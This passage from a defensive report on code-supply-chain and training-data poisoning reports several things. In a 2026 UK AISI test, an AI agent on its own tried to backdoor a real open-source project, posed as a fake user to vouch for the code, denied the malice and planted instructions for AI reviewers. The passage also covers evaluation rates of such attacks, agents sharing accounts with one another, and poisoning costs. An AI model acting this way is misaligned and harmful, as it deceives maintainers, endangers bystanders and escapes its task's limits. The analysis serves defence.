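This example uses an invented starting value of 20% for *p*. If nine in ten successful poisonings would have become public, the absence of known cases lowers *p* to about 2.4%. If one in twenty would have, *p* falls only to about 19%.

For a subtle attack, *d* is probably nearer the low figure. Tran and colleagues measured how often one of their poisoned models left out a proper check on input. The model left it out 90.9% of the time when the code in the prompt had the trigger formatting. Without the trigger, the rate was 5.8%, up from 3.4% before the poisoning. A tester would need to run about 1,200 suitable tasks on the poisoned model, and as many on a clean copy, to have a good chance of noticing that increase. A developer worried about its own training data has no clean copy, and an older model is a poor substitute because it differs from the new one in many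 harmless ways.

Somebody would then have to prove the cause, and the R1 case shows how hard that is even when the person who wrote the suspicious text helps make the accusation. The developer usually holds the evidence that would settle the question, and a developer that found poisoned files might remove them, retrain the model and say nothing.

The known cases also came to light in ways that a careful poisoner would avoid. Pliny and the people behind Poison Fountain wanted an audience, and PolinRider's malware attacks the people who run it. As with software backdoors, the record includes only the cases that someone noticed. Failed attempts are even less likely to be recorded, because a poisoned file that a filter throws away looks like any other rejected file.

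The lack of reported cases is stronger evidence against conspicuous attacks than against targeted ones. If a popular coding agent had often run a script from a stranger's website, or kept recommending the same malicious package, its users would have ended up with malware. Security companies, which look for malware every day, would probably have traced it back to the model. An attack that did this only when the agent was working in one company's code could have escaped notice.

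## How AI agents change the cost of a patient attack

AI agents can now do much of the work that took the xz attacker more than two years, which weakens the sceptics' argument that hardly anyone would put so much effort into an uncertain result. But agents can also read code that volunteers never had time to check, so planted code may become harder to hide.

In July 2026, during a security test, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented a user to vouch for the code, though nobody had told it to do either.

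### An agent picks a stranger's project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran the test and described it in its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026. Agents had to break into a simulated computer network and reach a goal such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous activity, to measure the most the models could do.

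In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. A single agent took most of the 17 actions. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) adds that the two models may not have faced the same conditions.

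That agent had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise. It found a repository whose name happened to match a keyword, which led it to a second developer. Neither developer was connected to AISI. The agent planned to put a backdoor into software that one of them maintained, wait for an automatic update to carry it onto a machine inside the exercise, and take over that machine. The plan was based on coincidences and could not have solved the task.

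The agent's pull request combined a working bug fix with hidden malware. If the maintainer had accepted it, the malware could have infected people who worked on the project or later downloaded its installers. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious. The agent denied this, edited its earlier changes to look harmless, and posed as a user of the software on a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. According to The Record, the agent timed its fake endorsements to look independent. It kept trying for 34 hours and went through three versions of the malware, but the maintainer refused the change.

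AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that several cases came close because the agent's success had depended on whether people were paying attention.

AISI's mistakes explain some of the behaviour. In a number of runs, faulty instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within its limits, but in others it had everything it needed and still behaved this way. It is also unclear whether the agent understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise.

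### Persistent but not patient

| | xz attacker | AISI's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 847 days before adding the backdoor | 34 hours in total |
| Earlier work on the project | Two years of mostly honest patches | None |
| Choice of target | A library that the login service loaded | A coincidental match |
| Supporting identities | Several probable sock puppets | At least one |
| Response when somebody noticed a problem | A false explanation and a new release | A denial and new malware |
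| Result | About a month in pre-release systems | Refused |

The agent copied several tactics from Jia Tan, the xz attacker, but did not first build the trust that made them work. By the time Jia Tan added the backdoor, nobody else had to approve the change. The agent was a stranger with a new account, and human review works best against strangers. Its failure is therefore weak evidence about what an agent could do after a year of honest patches. The agent also had no one directing it. A human attacker could have chosen a sensible target and told it to wait.

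Whether an agent can wait is a separate problem. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the incident for AISI with simulated websites. When the record of an agent's work gets too long, the agent continues from a summary of it. The researchers took Mythos 5's summary from just before it submitted the malicious code and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 went ahead every time. Adding a section with instructions not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

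As the task went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to state that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. An agent that keeps up a false identity for two years would have to work from a long chain of summaries, and could carry a mistake like that from one to the next. AISI's agent also failed to hold back even after a bystander had exposed it, whereas the xz attacker held back for 420 days after getting the power to change the project alone.

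Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each with a hacking challenge and notes on earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. The rates were 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and at most 1% for the other four. These figures count attempts to deliver the code and don't measure how often a real maintainer would have accepted it.

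The low rates are less reassuring than they look. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, tried in only 0.3% of runs, but the newer Anthropic models also suspected far more often that they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's figure has a different problem. In 89% of runs, the model stated that its tool results were fabricated.

The models' stated reasons for stopping may matter more to an attacker than how often they stopped. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, which a human accomplice might be able to remove.

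### Twenty-four false contributors

Researchers credit the Jia Tan account with more than 500 patches to various projects. If each patch took a person four hours, including discussion (an invented figure), 500 would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. If an agent wrote the patches and a person checked each one for ten minutes, the same number would take that person 83 hours. One person could then run 24 such identities in 2,000 hours.

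No single agent would have to run for two years, either. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these messages. An attacker could similarly pass an identity from one agent to the next, preferably through a more private channel.

AI does much less to shorten the wait for commit rights. Jia Tan waited 427 days, and much of that time depended on how quickly Collin came to rely on a stranger. Sending Collin patches faster might only have lengthened his review queue.

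Running many identities also raises the chance of exposure. Suppose each has a 2% chance per year of being unmasked, independently of the others. Over 847 days, one identity has about a 5% chance of exposure, but with 24 the chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.98^(24 × 2.32) ≈ 0.68

If investigators could link the accounts through shared writing habits or servers, discovering one might expose them all. The attacker might still accept that risk, because losing a fake contributor that took 83 hours to build is a much smaller setback than losing one that took a year.

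AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warned in July 2026 that attackers can use generative AI to produce well-commented code with convincing documentation, plausible commit histories and "synthetic maintainer identities". This would remove some of the clues that used to expose malicious packages, such as broken English and copied code. AWS gives no example of an AI-run identity that earned a maintainer's trust, and doesn't connect this use of AI to Sapphire Sleet, the North Korean group it blames for the attack on axios.

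Anyone can write two years of commits in an afternoon and date them as they like, but that doesn't give them a reputation with a maintainer. Collin trusted Jia Tan because of patches he had received and used himself. A fabricated history is more useful for impressing somebody who has never worked with the applicant.

Employers are often in that position, and Amazon has more direct evidence of North Korean activity in hiring. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* that the company's count of attempts by these suspected operatives to get hired had roughly doubled in a year. CJ Moses, a security executive at Amazon, said applicants were using AI to make false work histories harder to spot. Some of the increase may come from Amazon looking harder, and the count leaves out anyone Amazon missed.

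Unlike the xz attacker, someone targeting a code model's private post-training data might well have to apply for a job. If AI lets an operative apply to 50 contractors with a work history tailored to each, the attack doesn't depend on any particular contractor accepting.

### Reviewers get agents too

An AI reviewer could read every change to a project, including those a lone maintainer makes without review. It could also reread old code whenever a better model came out. An attacker who plants a flaw and waits would then need it to go undetected in every later review as well as the first.

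An AI reviewer would have caused the xz attacker little trouble for most of the 847 days, because nearly all of Jia Tan's patches were legitimate. Its best chance to catch the attack would have come in February 2024, and only if somebody had given it the release archive as well as the repository.

How much such a reviewer would help depends on how many attacks it catches and how often it raises false alarms. Earlier tests covered related tasks, and their results were mixed. MalGuard raised 31 false alarms on PyPI, a rate of about 0.05%, but its catch rate is unknown. It was also looking for malware, which is easier to recognise than a subtle flaw in a useful patch. The language models that checked Poison Fountain's code for faults did not agree closely with human reviewers.

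Real attacks are so rare that even a good reviewer would mostly raise false alarms. Take one million contributions, ten of them malicious, and a reviewer that catches nine of the ten. These numbers are invented. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the share of alarms that are real is

9 ÷ (9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0009

or about one in 1,100. At MalGuard's rate it would be about one in 57.

A single project might be able to handle the false alarms. A maintainer who receives 200 contributions a year would get two false alarms a year at the 1% rate. But at the assumed rate of attacks, the same maintainer would wait about 500 years for a real one, so it would take unusual discipline to keep checking each alarm as carefully as the first.

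AWS says attackers now write malware "for AI reviewers to approve", and expects them to hide instructions in comments and documentation telling an AI reviewer to pass the code. AISI's agent tried something similar in its pull request, planting instructions for any AI coding assistant that might examine it.

Ordinary mistakes by an AI reviewer may be more useful to a patient attacker than hidden instructions. The xz attacker couldn't test patches on Collin before submitting them, but an attacker who knows which model a project uses can privately try versions of a patch on it until one passes, then submit that version. A project could make this harder by using several models or keeping its choice secret, and a human reviewer would still add a check that the attacker couldn't test against in advance.

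Many projects are short of people to read contributions, and agents can use up the time of those they have. AISI's agent took up the time of a maintainer and at least one bystander over a single pull request. AISI and GitHub then had to remove what it had left behind and notify the people it had contacted. Honest machine-written contributions also take time to review. If a project received ten a week and each took 20 minutes to judge, its maintainer would lose more than three hours a week, which is a lot for someone who does the work as a hobby.

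That pressure could help a patient attacker. A maintainer with a long queue of machine-written patches might welcome a helpful co-maintainer, as Collin did. Or the maintainer might stop trusting newcomers, which would keep out both attackers and honest volunteers.

But AI may also make the attacker's help less valuable. Much of what Jia Tan offered was routine work, and a maintainer who can get that work from a coding agent has less reason to share control with a stranger. A coding agent might have helped Collin in this way, but it won't help people like Dominic Tarr, who wanted to be rid of event-stream.

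### What a poisoner saves

AI lowers the price of data poisoning more directly, because a poisoner doesn't have to wait for a maintainer. The 250,000 poisoned documents in Banerjee and Aarne's calculation come to about 287 million tokens. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, a model could write them for $2,870. A human programmer who wrote ten documents a day would need more than 68 years.

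Checking training data for poisoned files costs more than writing them. At the same price, having a model read all 4.9 trillion tokens in the training version of The Stack v3 would cost $49 million. Developers could spend less, since they usually pay less for the tokens a model reads than for those it writes, and they could use a smaller model or check only a sample. But they would still have to look through everyone's files, while the attacker pays only for the poisoned ones.

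Publishing on that scale is practical. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes people who automatically generated and published npm packages to collect cryptocurrency rewards. Sonatype had found about 15,000 such packages in April 2024. AWS found the packages by combining fixed rules with AI, so a poisoner would need to vary the files much more to avoid detection.

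Agents could also speed up rehearsals on small models, but they can't learn from GitHub which files a company's private filter will keep or which model a particular target will be using in a year.

AI agents also can't make the next model arrive sooner. If they cut the work on each attempt from a month to a day, an attacker could prepare 25 attempts in under four weeks, enough for one success on average at the invented 4% rate. But attempts published that close together would mostly end up in the same few training runs and tend to succeed or fail together. Spreading them over several generations of models could take years, however little work each one required.

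## Which software supply-chain defences would protect training data

Most software defences check that a release is what a project's maintainers meant to publish. That does little to protect training data, because a poisoner can be the maintainer of their own repository and publish poisoned files there on purpose. Good records are more useful. They can't keep poison out, but they help a developer respond once somebody finds it.

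The table shows how six defences apply to three past attacks and to insecure example code that someone leaves in their own GitHub repository for a crawler to collect. The xz and event-stream attackers had become maintainers, while the axios attackers stole a maintainer's npm credentials.

| Defence | xz utils | event-stream | axios | Poisoned repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second reviewer | Probably not | No | Only if releases also needed approval | No |
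| Releases rebuilt from public source | Yes, unless the attacker adapted | Yes, unless the attacker adapted | Probably | No |
| Provenance attestations | Only by forcing the script into the repository | Only by forcing the code into the repository | Yes, if installers had insisted on them | No |
| A week's wait | No | No | Yes | No |
| An inventory of components | No, but faster cleanup | No, but faster cleanup | No, but faster cleanup | No, but faster cleanup |
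| Rapid withdrawal | Kept it out of stable releases | Came after 52 days | Limited the damage | Protects only later models |

### A second reviewer and a second build

Requiring a second person to approve every change works best against a stolen account, but only if the rule covers every route to a release. Palo Alto Networks' security research group, Unit 42, reported that on 1 June 2026 an attacker used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to push commits that bypassed code review, and compromised at least 32 npm packages.

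A second reviewer would have been less likely to catch the other two attackers. Jia Tan hid the code in test files that nobody expected to be able to read, and the dependency right9ctrl added to event-stream was harmless at the time.

npm now lets projects put a person between the build and the release. Under staged publishing, which The Hacker News' *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (2026) describes, a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer passes a second login check and approves it. This should stop a thief who has only some of a maintainer's credentials. Jia Tan would have approved the malicious xz releases personally.

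Rebuilding releases from source would have been a better defence against xz, because the script that activated the backdoor was in the release archive but not in the public repository. Josefsson, in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, blames poor auditing of such differences and notes that checking every archive by hand is tedious and difficult. If an archive is reproducible, anyone can rebuild it from the repository and have a computer compare the result with the release. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS could have detected the XZ supply-chain attack*, similarly proposes rebuilding suspect packages from independently obtained archives and checking that the results match bit for bit. A comparison with the source would also have exposed flatmap-stream, whose harmful code was only in the copy on npm.

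However, an attacker who expected tarballs to be compared with the git repository could adapt. In the Debian mailing-list thread *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), Vincent Bernat argued that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the missing script there too. Another contributor answered that more developers build and test from the repository, so somebody might have noticed. Neither claim can be proved, but hiding the script in the public repository would at least have been riskier.

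A crawler that collects repositories does not download release archives, so a poisoner gains nothing by making an archive differ from its repository. Rebuilding the dataset would help against someone who tampers with it after collection. If a developer keeps the raw crawl and the filtering program, a colleague can run the filters again and compare the result with the files used in training. The comparison would reveal any file that an insider had added.

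Reviewing the data by hand is harder. ByteDance made about 3 million post-training examples for Seed-Coder, which is tiny compared with a crawl. If two people each spent a minute on every example, they would need 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Reading a random 1% would take 1,000 hours. If 250 of the examples were poisoned, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

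1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 0.92

But a single example with a weak encryption setting looks like an ordinary mistake, so the readers would have no reason to search for the other 249.

### What an attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of where and how a piece of software was built. It usually names the repository, the commit and the workflow (the automated script that built the release). *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that npm introduced attestations in 2023 and has generated them by default since July 2025 for projects that use trusted publishing. With trusted publishing, the build service gives the workflow a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent password to steal.

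Attestations can help investigators. When attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics in December 2024, they published their first malicious releases through the project's own workflow, which gave them valid attestations. They then used a leaked access token to upload a second batch, which had no attestations. Nesbitt notes that the difference let investigators tell the two batches apart.

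Two attacks in 2026 show that a valid attestation proves little about the code. OpenAPI React Query Codegen is a code generator with 671,000 downloads a month, according to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*. Sharma (2026), in *@7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Compromised Through an Exposed npm Publishing Workflow*, explains that its release workflow would publish the code in a pull request when somebody commented a set phrase on it, without checking whether that person was a maintainer. On 28 August, an outsider used the workflow to publish ten malicious versions, eight of them stable releases that appeared within about 20 minutes.

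Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported that all ten compromised packages had valid provenance. The attestations were accurate because the project's real workflow had built the packages, but it had built them from a stranger's code. npm has since stopped accepting releases triggered by a comment.

GHAPPIER, malware that fetches and runs other malware, reached npm through a maintainer's account. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports that someone used the account for 105 minutes on 9 September and rewrote the release workflow of the dforge-mcp package to publish unattended. The first malicious version broke the package's installation. The next one worked and was the latest version for about 36 minutes.

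The malicious release's attestation is still in a public log and correctly names the attacker's commit. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, wrote, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." A program that checked only the signature would have accepted the release, but a person who looked up the commit might have wondered why it changed the release workflow. CloudSEK recommends an automatic alert for such changes.

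Attackers also got valid attestations for malicious versions of packages from TanStack in May, Red Hat in June and AsyncAPI in July. The TanStack worm spread to packages from the AI company Mistral, according to Security Boulevard's *The TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack That Hit 170 Packages* (2026). Somebody had flagged the AsyncAPI weakness 58 days before the attack, and a fix was waiting for approval, according to Chainguard's *AsyncAPI supply chain compromise* (2026). Chainguard sells packages that it builds itself, and says its own comparison with the public source kept the malicious versions from its customers.

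For training data, an attestation could record which account published a file and when. A poisoner's files would pass verification, because the poisoner did publish them. But once somebody identified one bad file, the developer could use the record to look for everything else from the same source. CloudSEK traced GHAPPIER through at least 65 public repositories and 22 accounts. With good records, a developer could find everything in a dataset that came from those repositories and accounts, and remove it.

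### Waiting before use

Many malicious releases last only hours, so waiting briefly before updating avoids them. In 2026, GitHub made Dependabot, its tool for updating dependencies, wait three days before proposing a new version, except for security fixes. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 well-known attacks in which waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. According to Nesbitt's *Package Managers Need to Cool Down* (2026), William Woodruff had earlier found that eight of the ten attacks he examined lasted less than a week.

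Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because others install the new version first and get hacked. This is partly true. Automated scanners can examine a release that nobody has installed, but it took a user, Freund, to expose the xz backdoor. Debian's stable release avoided the backdoor because Debian tests new software for months on volunteers' machines, including Freund's.

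GitHub acknowledges that waiting does little against a dormant backdoor or a malicious maintainer. A one-week wait would not have caught the xz or event-stream compromises, which each took more than a month to discover.

A model developer could hold each crawl for a few months, then drop any repository that somebody had reported by then. This should remove a lot of ordinary malware but very little insecure example code, which can affect a model without first harming someone who would report it. Even accidental flaws in npm packages took a median of about 71 months to become public. A developer who waited that long would be training on code almost six years out of date, and about half of such flaws would still not be public.

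Waiting helps more against an attacker who can alter a page only briefly. Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages on a known schedule, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied, leaving editors no time to undo the change. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, cites an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order, or freezing edits until somebody has reviewed them. Neither measure would stop an attacker who leaves a poisoned file in their own repository for years.

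### Official advice on crawled data

The agencies' May 2025 guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI, though some of it is for people who build models. Its most specific advice is about datasets that store links instead of files. An attacker can buy an expired web address that appears in the dataset and replace what the link leads to. For some image datasets, buying enough addresses for an effective attack can cost as little as $60. The remedy is to store a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and reject any download that no longer matches. This detects changes made after the curator first collected the file, so it doesn't help if the file was already poisoned.

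According to the NSA guidance, crawled pages are difficult to verify because nobody curates them and there is no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies recommend relying on consensus, for instance by accepting an image and its caption only if the same pair appears on many websites.

That advice is hard to apply to code, because developers remove repeated files on purpose and a program that appears only once may be good. Developers could instead look for consensus about practices, by checking whether a file uses an encryption library the way most other programs do. This check would catch unusual weaknesses but miss common ones, so a sensible poisoner would choose a mistake that many programmers already make.

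The agencies also suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided there are few of them. Five months later, the Anthropic-led experiment with 250 documents gave reason to doubt this because extra clean text made almost no difference to the attack's success.

The agencies call filtering best-effort and would like model providers to describe their methods and give evidence that they work. Most leading developers keep their filters secret. ByteDance and Hugging Face have described theirs in some detail, but Seed-Coder's quality filter has no security criterion and the published steps for The Stack v3 include no malware scan. A developer that wanted to keep its rules secret could still run harmless marked files through its filters and publish the share that passed.

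### When somebody finds the poison late

A software bill of materials is an inventory of a program's components, often with the version and hash of each. It wouldn't have stopped any of the attacks in the table, but a company could have used it to check within minutes whether it had the affected version. OSV's *MAL-2026-15494* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists all ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, so a computer can check the inventory against it. This works only if somebody writes the entry, and nobody had written one for GHAPPIER when CloudSEK published its report 11 days after the attack.

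Magill suggests similar inventories for AI, listing which models a company uses and how their makers derived them. A model developer would need more detail, as the xz dates show.

Suppose a developer copied public repositories on 15 March 2024. Jia Tan had added the backdoor files on 23 February and replaced them with new versions on 9 March, but Freund did not publish his warning until 29 March. The copy would therefore have contained the hidden code before anyone knew about it. Even a week's wait would have ended on 22 March, a week before the warning.

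When the xz warning came, the developer could have used a dated snapshot to confirm that the files were in the crawl. To find out whether the files had reached a model, the developer would also have needed a record of what the filters kept and which training runs used it. That record would probably have shown that they had not, since the usual filters remove binary files.

The developer would also have had to decide what to do about Jia Tan's other code. The account had contributed to xz since 2021, so its patches would have been in snapshots from several years. Nobody knew in March 2024 that nearly all of these patches were harmless.

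The NSA guidance recommends recording changes to the data in a signed, append-only log, which people can add to but not secretly alter. A developer could then establish which version of a file a model had learned from, even after GitHub or the file's owner had deleted it. Banerjee also proposes signed records of how the developer trained the model and on what data. Regularly checking the weights against these records would reveal if an attacker had swapped in a different model after training.

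If the suspect files had reached a model, the developer would next need to test it. They could cut each file off just before the questionable line, ask the model to continue, and compare its answers with those of a model that never saw the files. This avoids running the whole dataset back through the model, which Banerjee suggests for developers who don't know which files to suspect. If the trigger is in the files, the test has a good chance of setting it off. A clean result would be less conclusive, because the attacker may have planted other files that nobody has found.

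If the test finds the behaviour, the developer may have to retrain. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can restart from one of them. But suppose 250 poisoned files are scattered at random through a 100-day training run. On average, the model meets the first of them after

100 ÷ 251 ≈ 0.4 days

so almost every checkpoint has already seen some poison. In the 250-document experiment, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor. A developer who trusted that result could restart from around day 40, when the model had seen about 100 of the files, and save 40% of the work. That would be a gamble, because the experiment tested only gibberish, on much smaller models than the leading ones.

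Poison in post-training data is easier to remove than poison in pretraining data, because the developer can go back to the model from before post-training. In either case, a company that runs the model on its own servers could switch users to an older model while it retrained the poisoned one.

Users would still have the code that the poisoned model wrote for them. If their software inventories recorded which model wrote each part, they could at least find the code that needed checking.

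### Would a patient contributor pass every check?

A developer could accept code only from accounts with a long history and many accepted contributions. Jia Tan would have passed this check easily, because it is based on past behaviour, and nearly all of Jia Tan's had been good.

Such checks would still make poisoning more expensive. Suppose a developer demanded a record like Jia Tan's and accepted no more than ten files from any one person. An attacker who wanted to plant 250 files would need 25 identities. At the earlier estimate of 83 hours of human work for each identity built with an AI agent, all 25 would take

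25 × 83 = 2,075 hours

or about a year of full-time work. Without the checks, one person with a new account could upload the files in an afternoon. A state could afford the extra year, but a prankster or a small protest project probably couldn't.

An attacker could avoid most of the work of building an account by stealing real programmers' accounts, as the PolinRider hackers do. But the owners may notice changes they didn't make, so the attacker has less control over how long the files stay up. Holding the crawl for a few months would therefore work better against stolen accounts than against ones the attacker built.

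Strict checks would also remove a lot of good training data. A limit of ten files per person would discard most of the work of the most productive programmers, and a rule requiring a long history would exclude nearly all beginners. It may be more practical to apply the strictest checks only to code that handles passwords, encryption and logins, where one bad pattern learned by a model could do the most harm.
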